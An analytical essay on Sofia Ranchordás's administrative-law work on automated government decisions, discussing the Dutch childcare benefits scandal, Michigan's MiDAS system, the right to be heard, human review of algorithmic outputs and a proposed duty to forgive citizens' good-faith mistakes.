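# Sofia Ranchordás on administrative law principles for automated decision-making

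## How automation changes the citizen's position before government

Sofia Ranchordás, a professor of administrative law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, studies what happens to people's rights when public authorities replace service counters, paper forms and officials with software. Administrative law governs how public authorities make decisions about people, such as a refused benefit, a tax assessment or a building permit, and how those people can challenge the decisions. Ranchordás argues that automated government leaves many citizens less able to exercise their rights, above all those who need help or make mistakes.

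Sofia Ranchordás's staff profile at Tilburg University lists a part-time professorship at Luiss Guido Carli in Rome and a five-year grant from the Dutch Research Council, awarded in 2022. That grant and money from Sweden's Wallenberg Foundation fund a project called Administrative Vulnerability. According to Lund University, the project runs from 2023 to 2028 and has research teams at Tilburg and Lund.

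In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordás (2024) describes administrative law as the operational arm of constitutional law. If a constitution promises social assistance, administrative law determines how a person applies, what proof the authority may ask for and where to object. French lawyers have traditionally stressed the organisation of the state and German lawyers the protection of the individual against it, but both traditions regulate a relationship between unequal parties. Much of the field concerns discretion, the freedom a statute gives an official to choose. Discretion allows an official to listen to someone in extraordinary circumstances and make an exception, but it also makes arbitrary decisions possible, so courts enforce its limits.

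### Online services, fixed rules and predictions

The phrase "digital government" covers several different changes. An authority that pays a childcare allowance, for example, can put the application form on a website and change nothing else, so that an official still decides. It can write the legal conditions into software as if-then rules, and the program then computes the allowance from the parents' income and the hours of care. Or it can train a model on past cases to estimate which applicants are likely to have made a false claim. In *Automated Government for Vulnerable Citizens*, an article on tax and benefits software, Ranchordás and Scarcella distinguish rule-based systems from machine learning and note that many public services still rely on the simpler technology. Most authorities use software to prepare a ranking or an analysis for an official, who then decides.

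These techniques go wrong in different ways. A web form shuts out people who lack an internet connection or the skill to use it. A coded rule that misreads the law repeats the error in every case, and it cannot account for circumstances its programmers did not foresee, though a lawyer can in principle read the rule and show the error. A prediction that is accurate for a group may still be wrong about a particular person. Ranchordás and Scarcella add that an authority that keeps retraining a model on new data may become unable to recreate the conditions of an earlier decision. Ranchordás often discusses these techniques together as "digitalisation and automation", so readers have to work out which one caused the harm in each example.

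### From paper law to suspected fraud

Ranchordás argues that legislators and courts shaped administrative law around human officials with human failings such as favouritism, fatigue and poor memory. Phone calls, paper checklists and face-to-face meetings also shaped how citizens contested decisions. Software has replaced much of that contact, but the underlying rules have not changed. Ranchordás accepts that automation reduces mistakes and inconsistency in decisions that need little discretion, and cites a suggestion by the legal scholars Coglianese and Hefter that people might one day claim a right to have an algorithm used. Problems arise when decisions depend on the individual case, because programmers may convert discretion into categories and leave the official who later handles the file with little or none of it.

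Designers of digital government services have to imagine a user, and they tend to imagine what Ranchordás calls the average citizen, who is literate, at ease online and able to deal with bureaucracy alone. Such people gain from digital government because they can apply at any hour and get a faster answer. Ranchordás and Scarcella trace the design to a principle of self-service, which tends to push out older forms of help, such as the civil servant who fills in a form for someone who cannot read it. It is hard to say how many people the design excludes. A 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 7 percent of Americans did not use the internet, but that figure does not include people who are online and still cannot work out what a government form requires.

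Predictive systems also disadvantage applicants by comparing them with groups in past data, such as single parents, people on low incomes or the residents of a neighbourhood. The authority then watches some people more closely because of how others behaved. In Ranchordás's view, citizens lose some control over their future as a result, since they may well act differently from what their group's record suggests. Officials also find more mistakes in the groups they check more closely, whether or not those groups make more.

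Officials may read mistakes as fraud, although a mismatch between two databases does not show intent and may not even show a mistake. Ranchordás (2020), in *Bureaucracy and Vulnerability in the (Digital) Administrative State*, a post on a constitutional law blog, describes Australia's automated welfare payments. When a recipient did not respond, or the database had gaps, the system filled in a fortnightly income figure from the national tax office. If that figure is a year's income spread evenly, someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appears to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including during the months on benefits. A crude fixed rule, without machine learning, is enough to create an apparent debt that the citizen has to disprove.

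### Vulnerability as something bureaucracy produces

In this body of work, a vulnerable citizen is a person whose lasting or temporary circumstances make it hard to deal with bureaucracy unaided. In *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, Ranchordás (2022) gives blindness as an example of a lasting circumstance, and extreme poverty or the death of a loved one as examples of temporary ones. She follows the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who holds that anyone can become vulnerable and that Western law wrongly takes the independent, fully functioning adult as its standard subject.

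The 2024 chapter places more of the responsibility on the state. Ranchordás describes vulnerability as primarily a social construct, produced by laws and procedures that ignore how factors such as age, gender and income combine in one person's life. A complicated form that people must complete without help creates vulnerability that a simpler form would not. The same person can therefore be vulnerable when dealing with one agency and capable when dealing with another, and the obvious remedy is to change the procedure.

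In *Empathy as a Public Value*, Beck and Ranchordás (2024) use the term administrative vulnerability for circumstances in which citizens suffer an infringement of their fundamental rights or cannot enforce them. The term covers both people who cannot get into an online service and people whom a biased model flags. They borrow from the philosopher Florencia Luna the idea that vulnerability comes in layers. A well-off man in the middle of a bureaucratically burdensome divorce may need help, while someone with a documented learning disability and a supportive partner may not. This approach is more realistic than a list of vulnerable groups but harder to administer, and Beck and Ranchordás acknowledge the criticism that universal vulnerability is difficult to put into practice and can lead to paternalism. An agency that wanted to spot loneliness or a divorce in advance would also have to collect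 more information about people's private lives, and Ranchordás already objects that the state treats citizens as data points.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over its treatment of parents who received childcare allowance. For years the tax authorities had wrongly accused families of fraud and ordered more than half of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some parents went bankrupt, lost their homes or lost custody of their children. Press reports at the time put the number of families at more than 20,000, and Ranchordás also gives 26,000 for 2011 to 2021, but both are early counts.

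The law on repayment determined the size of the debts. As the Dutch parliamentary inquiry of 2020 recorded it, Section 26 required parents to return the whole amount if an authority had paid benefits that it should not have paid. A parent who received 10,000 euros but was entitled to 9,500 would owe 500 euros under a proportionate rule and 10,000 under full repayment. According to the press reports that Ranchordás cites, officials pursued families over errors as small as a missing signature.

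The tax authorities also used a risk-classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong. The inquiry found that the model included an indicator for Dutch citizenship from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and described the process as discriminatory. More than half of the affected families had an immigrant background. Parents who went to court mostly lost. The inquiry concluded that the administrative courts, including the Council of State (the highest court for such cases), had for years helped to maintain a ruthless application of the rules that went beyond what the law required.

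Ranchordás has given different accounts of how much algorithms contributed to the affair. In the 2020 post, Ranchordás wrote that it "cannot be blamed on technology as such" and attributed it to human bias, performance indicators, incompetence and a lack of values, while cautioning that the public did not yet know enough. In 2022, Ranchordás wrote that "sets of algorithms" had mistakenly labelled the families as fraudsters. The 2024 chapter combines the two accounts, attributing the affair to a tough and inflexible fraud policy, officials reduced to gatekeepers, and algorithms that reacted to any departure from the model of a good citizen.

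The inquiry's findings fit the 2020 answer better. Without the model, but with the same statute and courts, officials would have picked files by some other method, and the families they picked would still have faced losing the entire allowance over a small fault. If the model had stayed but repayment had been proportionate, the selection would still have discriminated, which is a serious wrong in itself, but a parent with a small error would have owed a small sum. The dates also support the 2020 answer. The authorities told a first group of 300 families in 2014 that they would lose their benefits, two years before the documented use of the citizenship indicator began, although the inquiry's "at least" means it may have been used earlier.

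The model helps explain who came under suspicion, but the repayment rule is a much better explanation of why suspicion ruined people. The model was probably not the only influence on who was suspected. The 2020 post mentions reports that caseworkers had brought up parents' past addictions, which is ordinary human prejudice. The share of immigrants among the victims cannot show how much the model contributed unless it is compared with their share among all recipients.

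It is harder to divide the blame between the statute and the people who applied it. The inquiry found that the legislation left little or no room for individual circumstances, and that the courts had been harsher than the law required. If both findings are right, judges could have prevented some of the harm without new legislation.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, is a better example of harm from automation itself. Michigan's unemployment agency used it to check that payments went only to eligible people, and then increasingly to find fraud. The agency shed more than 400 workers, and the number of fraud cases it detected rose fivefold. Penalties reached 400 percent of the disputed amount.

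Ranchordás reports three error rates for the system, and they do not measure the same thing.

- The 85 percent rate covers 40,195 cases that MiDAS decided between October 2013 and September 2015 with no human involvement. It implies about 34,000 wrong findings, which matches the number of false fraud accusations that the article gives.
- The 44 percent rate covers cases in which a human had some part.
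- The 93 percent rate comes from a press report of July 2017. The article links it to accusations that the system generated without human review, but gives no case total for it.

The 85 and 93 percent figures cannot both be the error rate for the same set of fully automated decisions, so the one with a known total is safer to use. All three figures are most naturally read as shares of fraud findings that were wrong, not as the share of unemployed people whom the system wrongly accused, which would be far lower. The 44 percent figure shows that a very large number of errors remained even when an official was involved, which bears directly on the legal demand for a human in the loop. However, the gap between 85 and 44 percent does not measure the benefit of human review, because the cases that officials looked at may have differed from the rest.

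The procedures around the software made its errors hard to correct. Ranchordás relies here on a federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The system sent suspects multiple-choice questionnaires that didn't explain why they were suspected and whose wording led people to admit fraud inadvertently. Notices went to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants no longer opened, and many people read them only after the thirty-day appeal period had ended. The state's auditor found that staff had answered or returned none of the last 50,000 calls to the agency's help line. Meanwhile, the agency could garnish wages and seize tax refunds to collect sums of up to 187,000 dollars.

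In Michigan, software made the accusations and often the findings, while the Dutch model scored files within a system that people ran harshly. The MiDAS case supports nearly all of Ranchordás's diagnosis, including her point that mistakes are confused with fraud. But managers, not the software, were responsible for the unanswered phone calls. Lawyers and courts also corrected the Michigan errors sooner, and Ranchordás credits them and activists with keeping the scandal shorter than the Dutch one.

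### Administrative empathy

Ranchordás responds by proposing administrative empathy, a duty of public authorities to gather several perspectives on citizens' needs, both when they design systems and after they make a decision. She uses "empathy" mainly to mean understanding a situation from another person's position, and she rejects the idea that officials should decide by emotion or regularly grant exceptions.

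The duty applies first to the choice of whether to automate at all. Ranchordás believes poverty calls for a human approach with minimal automation. Where an authority does automate, it should keep an offline route open, test its forms with people unlike the average citizen and preserve meaningful contact when a decision can change someone's life. Some automation already serves this purpose. Louisiana has used its food-assistance records to enrol people in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, without a separate application. Estonia offers new parents the benefits they are entitled to, and the parents only have to confirm.

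After a decision, authorities should collect the information that an automated system missed, and courts should do the same under narrower conditions. There is also a duty at this stage to forgive some mistakes made in good faith, but how far it extends depends on the statute. Ranchordás places this duty mainly on public authorities, who do not write the statutes. If Section 26 really left no choice, a Dutch official who had listened to every parent would still have had to demand the full sum.

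Critics of empathy in law fear inconsistency and favouritism, and the evidence gives them some support. Ranchordás cites Jensen and Pedersen, who found that empathy affects officials' discretionary decisions and often depends on citizens' attitude towards them, and people in distress are not always polite. Ranchordás replies that institutions can set the terms on which officials exercise empathy, so that it depends less on temperament. That seems right, but it makes the proposal depend on guidance that nobody has yet written.

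The later proposal is also weaker than the 2022 one. Beck and Ranchordás write that empathy concerns the citizen's experience more than the outcome, and that people may feel heard even when the decision stays the same. Their example is a research funder that learned to write kinder rejection letters. A kinder letter would have changed very little for a family with a debt of tens of thousands of euros. Under the 2022 proposal, by contrast, evidence that an authority gathers after a decision can lead it to reverse that decision.

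## Good administration, the right to be heard and transparency

European law already gives people a right to be heard before an authority decides against them. This right is part of what European lawyers call good administration, a group of duties that Ranchordás accepts. She also argues that automated government must leave citizens a practical way to interact with the authority that decides about them.

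### Article 41 and the authorities it binds

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles every person to have their affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. Its second paragraph lists three specific guarantees.

- The authority must hear a person before it takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely.
- A person may see their own file, subject to legitimate interests in confidentiality and in professional and business secrecy.
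- The authority must give reasons for its decisions.

The rest of the article deals with compensation and with the languages in which people may write to the EU.

Article 41 binds only the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, such as the border agency Frontex, and not a Dutch or Spanish benefits office. Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation* (2023), explain that most of the same duties also bind national authorities when they apply EU law, because the EU's Court of Justice treats them as general principles of EU law. When a national authority applies purely national law, as it does for many welfare benefits, citizens depend on their own country's legislation and courts. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), compares a range of legal systems and finds a common core of safeguards for automated decisions, including access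 to information, participation by the people affected and a chance to contest the result. Countries differ a good deal in how far they take each safeguard.

Under the case law, authorities also have a duty of care. They must gather and examine all the information that might affect the result, and that information must be accurate, reliable and consistent. Software makes this duty more important, because a program applies its rule to whatever data it receives.

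Ranchordás agrees that these principles can already secure transparency, diligence and explanations. But she thinks good administration in the digital age also means a "meaningful administration", in which citizens can actively interact with government and officials see them as individuals. This addition addresses a real gap, because an agency can provide a comment box, upload the file to a portal and attach a standard paragraph of reasons without anyone considering what the citizen wrote.

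### From meaningful contact to human contact

In 2022 Ranchordás described a right to meaningful contact with government. Under this right, a life-changing transaction calls for more than an automated email, though people are not entitled to deal with a public servant in every case. She suggested telephone lines whose staff can give substantial help, an idea the Dutch Council of State had also raised as adviser to the government. Besides an offline route, she wanted institutions that reach out to people and keep up a relationship with them, however digital the rest of the administration becomes.

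In 2024 Ranchordás made a "first appeal" for a right to human contact and left the details to future scholarship. The definition is looser than that of her 2022 proposal, although the name sounds stricter. Human contact means diligent, thorough and meaningful interaction, through which citizens feel seen and find out what administrative law can offer them. Ranchordás again rejects requiring personalised service in every case, which she considers unrealistic, inefficient and likely to cause severe inconsistencies. The 2022 version set a threshold, the life-changing transaction, but the 2024 version leaves open when the right applies, whether a telephone call would satisfy it and what a court should do if an agency refused.

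The word "human" comes from digital constitutionalism, scholarship on how constitutional values apply to digital power. Ranchordás cites two scholars in this field, Celeste and De Gregorio, who read EU data protection law as a message that human dignity takes priority over economic efficiency. Her own proposal is more cautious because she insists that efficiency must remain central to administrative law.

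Ranchordás also makes a more practical argument. Highly digital states such as Denmark assume that citizens can manage alone or with help from relatives and volunteers. A woman who needs her nephew to log in for her has to show him her income, and perhaps her debts and medical history too. Help from agency staff would protect her privacy and independence as well as her benefit. This argument supports a right to assistance better than a right to feel seen. A court could also enforce a right to assistance more easily, because it can establish whether an agency offered help.

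### Inclusive design and the Estonian example

Ranchordás calls administrative empathy before a decision "ex ante empathy". It includes plain language, pre-filled forms, training for officials and computer lessons for adults. The French government runs a website that lists common mistakes people make when dealing with the government and offers checklists for events such as a birth, a house move or a death in the family. Ranchordás concedes that the site reaches only people who are already online and can find it.

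Her best example is Estonia, where new parents only have to confirm an offer of benefits, so they have no form to fill in wrongly. This works because a child has a digital identity from birth and agencies exchange records through a network called X-Road. The law also forbids institutions from asking people for information that a connected database already holds. Ranchordás cites an estimate that digital government saves Estonians thirty minutes per transaction, or 5.4 working days per person each year. With an eight-hour day, that implies about 86 transactions per person each year, which seems high, so the annual total needs some caution.

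Ranchordás warns that a larger and more diverse country could not easily copy Estonia's infrastructure and constitutional framework. The type of benefit also matters, because software can safely act on a recorded fact such as a birth, but it is much harder to tell from a database whether someone is too ill to work or whether two former partners really live apart.

Estonia also complicates the case for a right to human contact, because parents there deal with hardly anyone. The example suggests that people need less contact when reliable records settle the matter, and that agencies could spend the time they save on cases that require a conversation. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) hopes for the same shift in the United States, where federal employees spend on average only 2 percent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies. But nothing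 guarantees this shift, and Ranchordás observes that many governments have used digital technology mainly to cut costs and tighten enforcement.

### What transparency can and cannot do

France has gone further than most countries in making public authorities' algorithms transparent. Since 2016 its administrative code has required authorities to tell people when an algorithm was used in a decision about them and, on request, to explain the criteria and their weighting. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience disappointing, because the details of a system may do little to explain one person's result.

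In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court recognised the right of Civio, a non-profit organisation, to see the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a social subsidy. Civio can use the code to check whether the program applies the legal conditions correctly to everybody, but the code does not show an applicant which income figure the program used in her case. Ferrari Zumbini describes a general move from handing over documents to making decisions intelligible, and warns that a mass of technical material can make a system harder to examine.

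Galetta and Hofmann think the reasons for each decision should state that the authority used an automated tool, identify the databases and show how the data led to the result. They are wary of software that constructs a plausible reason from an opaque model's output, since that reason may differ from the considerations that produced the result. A citizen might then disprove a reason that never affected the outcome.

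Ranchordás thinks that administrative lawyers have concentrated on opacity and giving reasons, and have overlooked a broader problem. The people she worries about may never apply for a benefit, or may miss the deadline, so a good explanation comes too late to help them.

### Officials who confirm the result

Many lawmakers rely on a human in the loop, an official who must review or approve what the system produces. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an agency that adds an official's signature can argue that the restriction no longer applies. Ranchordás doubts the signature changes much. Agencies lack staff and money, officials have little training, and an automated analysis looks scientific, so officials tend to confirm it. They also enter the process too late, or not at all.

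Psychologists call part of this automation bias, a tendency to rely on a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Galetta and Hofmann add that to check a result from scratch, an official would have to search all the relevant databases by hand, which is often impossible and nearly always slow. Officials have to do this extra work only if they depart from the system's suggestion, so what looks like bias may simply be a response to the procedure.

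If that is right, officials would need access to the underlying records and time to read them, as well as training. Suppose a system flags 500 people a week and a proper check takes two hours. The agency would then need 1,000 hours of work a week, or 25 officials working forty hours each. If it employs five, each file gets 24 minutes. Ranchordás is therefore right to insist that meaningful intervention starts early, when authorities set their enforcement budgets.

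### Checking one result against another

Ranchordás wants governments to create internal and external procedures for contesting automated results. She does not define either term, but presumably officials should be able to challenge a result inside the agency, and citizens from outside it. To keep the cost down, she suggests triangulation, which means comparing the result with the output of other software or with a separate investigation.

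She gives the idea one sentence and does not discuss whether the second check would make different mistakes from the first, which it must do to be useful. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 honest claimants and its software wrongly flags 5 percent of them, or 500 people. If a second program has the same error rate but its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag only about 25 of those 500. If both programs use the same faulty employment records, all 500 may remain under suspicion, and the programs' agreement will make the accusations look stronger.

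Requiring two programs to agree also means missing more fraud. If each program independently detects 80 percent of real fraud, both will detect only 64 percent of it. An agency could reduce that loss by sending disagreements to an investigator instead of dropping them, but it would still need to hear the citizen, who may be the only person who knows that the record is wrong.

### A fraud notice in a dormant account

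Suppose a man claims unemployment benefit until he starts a job on 1 June, but his employer wrongly enters the start date as 1 May. In the autumn, the agency's software compares the two records and finds that he appears to have received both wages and benefit for a month. It posts a fraud notice to his online benefits account, which he has not opened since June. He does not respond within the thirty days allowed, and an official confirms the finding. Michigan's MiDAS system sent notices to accounts of this kind. Suppose also that the agency in this example owes the man every duty of good administration.

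The man has a strong argument that he never had a real opportunity to be heard. The agency will argue that it gave him a hearing because the notice invited a reply. Digital notice is not unlawful in itself, and Ranchordás notes that the European Court of Human Rights accepted the Dutch shift to digital notifications as proportionate, given how many people have internet access. But internet access does not help the man if he has no reason to open the account, and the agency could see from its login records that he had not opened it.

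The right to see his file would help him a great deal if he knew the file existed, because he would spot the wrong date at once. Reasons that mentioned only undeclared income would help much less. To give useful reasons, the agency would have to identify the employer's record, give the dates and explain why it inferred dishonesty. The duty of care is the most useful existing duty here because it does not require him to act. The agency had two conflicting records and could have asked the employer for a payslip before alleging fraud.

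Publishing the source code would not help, because the program compares the dates correctly but one of them is false. The official who reviews the case sees a mismatch followed by a month without a reply, which looks like confirmation. A second program would repeat the error if it relied on the employer's entry, but would expose it if it relied on the wage payments, which began in June.

Meaningful contact would require a letter or phone call that reached him, and a staff member with the power to correct the date. A court could derive much of this from the right to be heard and the duty of care. Ranchordás's proposal adds most when the man replies, because somebody then has to deal with his answer.

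### Whether existing principles are enough

Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has more confidence in the software and the law. American courts have never demanded exhaustive explanations from agencies. An official who penalises a food company for storing perishable food too warm need not explain how a thermometer works, only show that it reports temperatures accurately. Similarly, an agency could describe its algorithm in general terms, state the algorithm's objective and show that it performs at least as well as the existing process. That process can be very poor. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of one Social Security office, where the fifteen most active judges granted anywhere from under 10 percent to over 90 percent of disability claims.

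If those judges had similar cases, the spread is indefensible and a serious reason not to treat human decisions as the safe default. It also weakens the thermometer comparison, because an engineer can test a thermometer against a known temperature, but officials who disagree this much are a poor standard for testing software. Coglianese suggests that expert panels could examine cases where the software and the officials differ. That might work for eligibility, but fraud cases often depend on what a person intended, and the panel would have to ask that person.

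Coglianese also sees a gap in the law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the leading American case on fair procedure, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Cheap and accurate software does well on that test even if nobody listens to the citizen. Coglianese therefore proposes a right to human empathy, meaning extra engagement and help for people who face automated processes, and repeats the proposal in The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State*. Coglianese rejects a right to a human decision, because such a right would preserve human errors for the sake of human attention. Ranchordás takes a similar position but cares more about whether contact can change the result. The man in the example would get little help from a sympathetic listener who could not correct the employment date.

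Galetta and Hofmann also believe that good administration remains the right standard, but they demand more of the authorities: legislation must set the criteria in advance, and a court must be able to trace the data behind each decision. In a 2022 case on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice ruled out self-learning software that changes its own assessment criteria without human intervention or review. Galetta and Hofmann read this as a ban on systems that nobody can review, not on all machine learning. They add that because slow administration is bad administration, authorities may sometimes have a duty to automate. Judges could apply this standard more easily than Ranchordás's, since a judge can check whether an agency documented its data but would struggle to decide whether a citizen felt seen. However, it does less than hers for people whose cases never reach a court.

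Individual rights of any kind are poorly suited to correcting large-scale errors. The rights to be heard, to see one's file and to receive reasons arise once an authority is handling a particular person's case. With software, the agency often makes the decisive choice earlier, when it selects the data and writes the rule, and citizens usually cannot challenge that choice in advance. One faulty rule can then produce thousands of wrong decisions. If everyone has to object separately, many people won't, and the courts may be unable to handle the objections of those who do. Requiring an independent body to approve systems before agencies use them would address the problem more directly. Ranchordás goes part of the way by proposing possibly compulsory assessments of the effects on human rights and public values, including whom a digital service excludes. She does not specify who should carry them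 out, and an agency that assesses its own project has an incentive to overlook its faults.

Ranchordás's view of the existing law seems to have changed less between 2022 and 2024 than her conclusions suggest. In 2022 she concluded, citing Coglianese, that its principles were flexible enough to accommodate many of the challenges of automation. In 2024 she concluded that constitutional and administrative law had both failed to adapt. But she had already written in 2022 that legal frameworks designed for paper bureaucracy do not fit automated decisions, and in 2024 she still relied on the established principles for diligence and explanations. Both conclusions can be true if the principles are flexible but courts, legislators and agencies have not used that flexibility.

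On that reading, judges could provide much of the protection without a new right. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a reason not to count on them, since the courts there upheld harsh decisions for years. Even a willing judge, who can annul the fraud finding against the man with the dormant account, cannot easily make the agency hire people to answer its telephones. For that, a right to human contact would need legislation and money, and Ranchordás does not specify in her first appeal what the legislation should contain.

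## Forgiving mistakes and providing remedies

Ranchordás thinks automated government treats false information in a benefits file too similarly whether it comes from a citizen's mistake, a fault in the authority's own system, or a lie. She proposes a duty to forgive some of the mistakes that people make in good faith.

### Mistakes, system errors and fraud

A citizen who reports late, ticks the wrong box or leaves out a fact without meaning to deceive anyone has made a mistake. The authority should correct it and may have good reason to waive the penalty. A system error starts with the authority's own bad data or badly written rule, and the citizen may have done everything correctly. An authority that discovers such an error should correct it, and has nothing to forgive. The heaviest penalties are meant for fraud, which requires intent.

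Ranchordás reports that Michigan's MiDAS system worked from incomplete data and did not distinguish intentional fraud from administrative error. A mismatch between two records cannot show which of the two occurred. The agency could have used the same technology but had an official investigate each mismatch.

Ranchordás also thinks automation removed a source of leniency, because officials at the counter occasionally overlooked a first mistake. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work they admire, makes the same point: a small error that an official might once have corrected or waived can now become very costly to put right. Diane Ring, who also reviewed the article for Jotwell, adds that governments now hold so much data that everyone's mistakes are easier to see, especially those of vulnerable people. Ranchordás gives no figures for how often officials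 used to overlook mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much leniency has been lost. She accepts that human officials can also be inflexible and unwilling to listen.

### What the duty to forgive requires

The duty covers mistakes made in good faith by people in exceptional circumstances. Ranchordás includes severe illness, extreme poverty and any other personal difficulty that explains why someone could not have acted better. Officials would decide case by case, guided by proportionality and by whether the citizen could have acted differently in the circumstances. In European administrative law, proportionality broadly means that a measure must serve its purpose and must not burden the person more than that purpose justifies.

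Ranchordás suggests four things an authority could do:

- excuse a missed deadline
- give the citizen more time to produce evidence
- hold further hearings to understand the citizen's position
- take on the burden of proof, so that the authority has to prove what its automated system detected

All four are changes to procedure. A late objection gets considered but can still fail, and none of the changes cancels a debt by itself. The word "forgive" suggests more than that. Ranchordás describes the aim as giving vulnerable people a second chance to exercise their rights, which describes these changes better.

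Unlike the other measures, moving the burden of proof mainly helps people who made no mistake. The man whose employer had entered the wrong start date, for example, would no longer have to prove when he began work. Ranchordás proposes this protection for vulnerable citizens, and the first of the two Jotwell reviewers supports it. But a healthy, well-paid person accused of fraud because of a faulty system has just as strong a claim to it, since an authority should normally have to prove its accusations.

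Extreme poverty is also a difficult condition because it is common among people who claim welfare benefits, though it may be exceptional in the population as a whole. An agency that treated it as a possible ground for forgiveness would have to consider forgiveness in a large share of its cases, and Ranchordás does not want numerous exceptions. She could avoid this conflict by asking whether poverty explains the particular mistake, for instance because a claimant could not pay for a phone connection and missed a message.

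The duty falls first on public authorities. It applies to courts only under narrower conditions, which Ranchordás does not specify. This order makes sense because an authority can correct a file in a week, while a judge sees only the people who manage to appeal. Legal traditions also differ on how far judges should go. Ranchordás notes that French legal doctrine is reluctant to let judges show kindness to a party, because a judge's task is to decide the dispute as the parties have defined it.

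### The French right to make a mistake

In 2018 the French legislature adopted a *droit à l'erreur*, or right to make a mistake. It protects people who break a rule for the first time or make a factual slip when giving information about their situation. If they correct the mistake on their own initiative or within a period the authority sets, the authority may not fine them or withhold a benefit they are due. The protection does not cover bad faith or fraud, which the authority must prove if the citizen disputes the accusation.

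The statute does not cover sanctions that EU law requires, sanctions for breaking rules that directly protect public health, safety or the environment, sanctions under a contract, or sanctions that regulators impose on the professionals they supervise. Because it covers only sanctions, a person who was overpaid generally still has to repay the excess.

Ranchordás calls this limited empathy, because the conditions are narrow and well defined. She wrote in 2022 that little was known outside France about how authorities applied the right, and warned that the right might promise too much.

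The French rule and Ranchordás's duty protect different people. The French rule does not require a person to be ill or poor, so a well-organised person who makes one mistake gets the full benefit. But it covers only first-time mistakes, which disadvantages someone with a chronic illness or poor literacy, who is likely to make the same mistake again. Ranchordás's duty has no first-time condition, but it does not help a person who just forgot.

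### Late objections in Dutch law

In the Netherlands, people normally have six weeks to object to an official decision. Under Article 6:11 of the General Administrative Law Act, an authority must still consider a late objection if the person cannot reasonably be blamed for the delay. The courts applied this exception strictly for years, but Ranchordás cites a Council of State ruling of 22 January 2020 as a sign that they were becoming more lenient.

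Drahmann (2020), an administrative lawyer at Leiden University, published that ruling with a commentary. The owners of an Amsterdam flat had signed up for a government e-mail service that alerts people to decisions about their neighbourhood, and had ticked every option for permits near their address. In December 2017 the city granted a permit to create five dwellings on the three floors above them. It published the permit under "other" in a category meant for general information such as opening hours and household waste. The owners therefore got no alert, and they objected 18 days late. The Council of State excused the delay and ordered the city to decide on the objection. A footnote in Ranchordás's article wrongly describes the case as being about people who failed to use a building permit within a year.

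The ruling is a weak precedent for forgiveness because the city, not the owners, had made the mistake. Drahmann also doubts that it started a new line of case law. In 2017 the same court had refused to help a man who had not learned of a permit because the e-mail service had a long technical fault. In 2020 the judges repeated that citizens are themselves responsible for finding out about permits, and did not say they had changed their view. Drahmann nevertheless welcomes the result as part of a broader shift towards the citizen's point of view.

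Drahmann (2021), in *Verschoonbare termijnoverschrijding en de berichtenbox*, discusses a later benefits case that went further, decided on 9 September 2021 by the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social security disputes. An older couple had applied for an income supplement. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays the supplement, refused to process the application because it had not received an identity number it had asked for. It placed the decision in the husband's digital government inbox. He had activated the inbox in 2015, but the bank had sent him everything by post for two years, and he received no e-mail about the new message. He objected 48 days late.

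The tribunal held that the authority should have checked whether he really wanted digital messages without e-mail alerts. A single letter would have been enough. Where an authority has not checked, it may not normally hold the delay against a citizen who objects within six weeks of learning about the decision, rather than the two weeks the bank had argued for. The authority can still do so if it shows, for example, that the person knowingly gave up the alerts, or opened the inbox and left the message unread.

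This ruling is much closer to what Ranchordás wants. The husband had failed to tick a box, and the judges accepted that digital communication had been too demanding for many citizens. They derived the protection from the duty of care and from access to a court, without needing a new duty to forgive. They made it a general rule, so he did not have to show that he was ill or poor.

Dutch courts have since loosened the test again. VBK (2023), a Dutch law firm, reported that an advocate general, who advises the highest administrative courts, had called for a more generous approach to late objections. It also described a draft bill, published for early consultation in January 2023, that would lengthen the periods for objections and appeals. The grand chamber of the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal followed up the advice on 30 January 2024 with a ruling that, according to VBK's *Verschoonbare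 termijnoverschrijding* (2024), relaxed the strict approach in several respects.

Forgiveness still has limits. In March 2026, the Dutch gambling regulator refused to excuse a late objection because it had announced its decisions correctly and the person had raised no special personal or external circumstances (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026). It added that it could not weigh the interests involved. On that reading, the size of the penalty is irrelevant once the delay is the person's own fault, whereas it would matter under a proportionality test. The regulator also expected the person to raise any special circumstances, but people in serious difficulty may not know that they should.

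Ranchordás's American example comes closer to forgiveness in the ordinary sense. In *Henderson v. Shinseki* (2011), a Korean War veteran with a mental illness had filed a benefits appeal 15 days after a 120-day deadline. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the deadline did not have to be applied rigidly. The Court relied on the design of the veterans' system, in which the government must help claimants gather evidence and give them the benefit of the doubt. Ranchordás concludes that courts should read any deadline in light of the purpose of the law that sets it. That supports leniency in welfare law, but much less in a dispute between neighbours over a building permit, where somebody else is relying on the decision.

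### A parent who reports extra income late

Suppose a mother receives 800 euros a month in childcare allowance. On 1 March she starts working a few more hours, which lowers her entitlement to 750 euros. She should report the change within a month, but her son is seriously ill in hospital and she doesn't report it until 1 July. By then she has received 3,200 euros over four months, 200 more than she was entitled to. Meanwhile, the agency's software has compared her wages with her allowance and flagged her for possible fraud.

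Applying the rules strictly could ruin her financially. Under the rule that the Dutch authorities applied in the childcare benefits scandal, she would have to repay the full 3,200 euros. An agency with Michigan's maximum penalty of 400 percent could claim the 200 euros she was overpaid plus an 800 euro penalty. Her reasons for being late would not matter under the Dutch rule, and would matter under the Michigan penalty only if someone asked about them.

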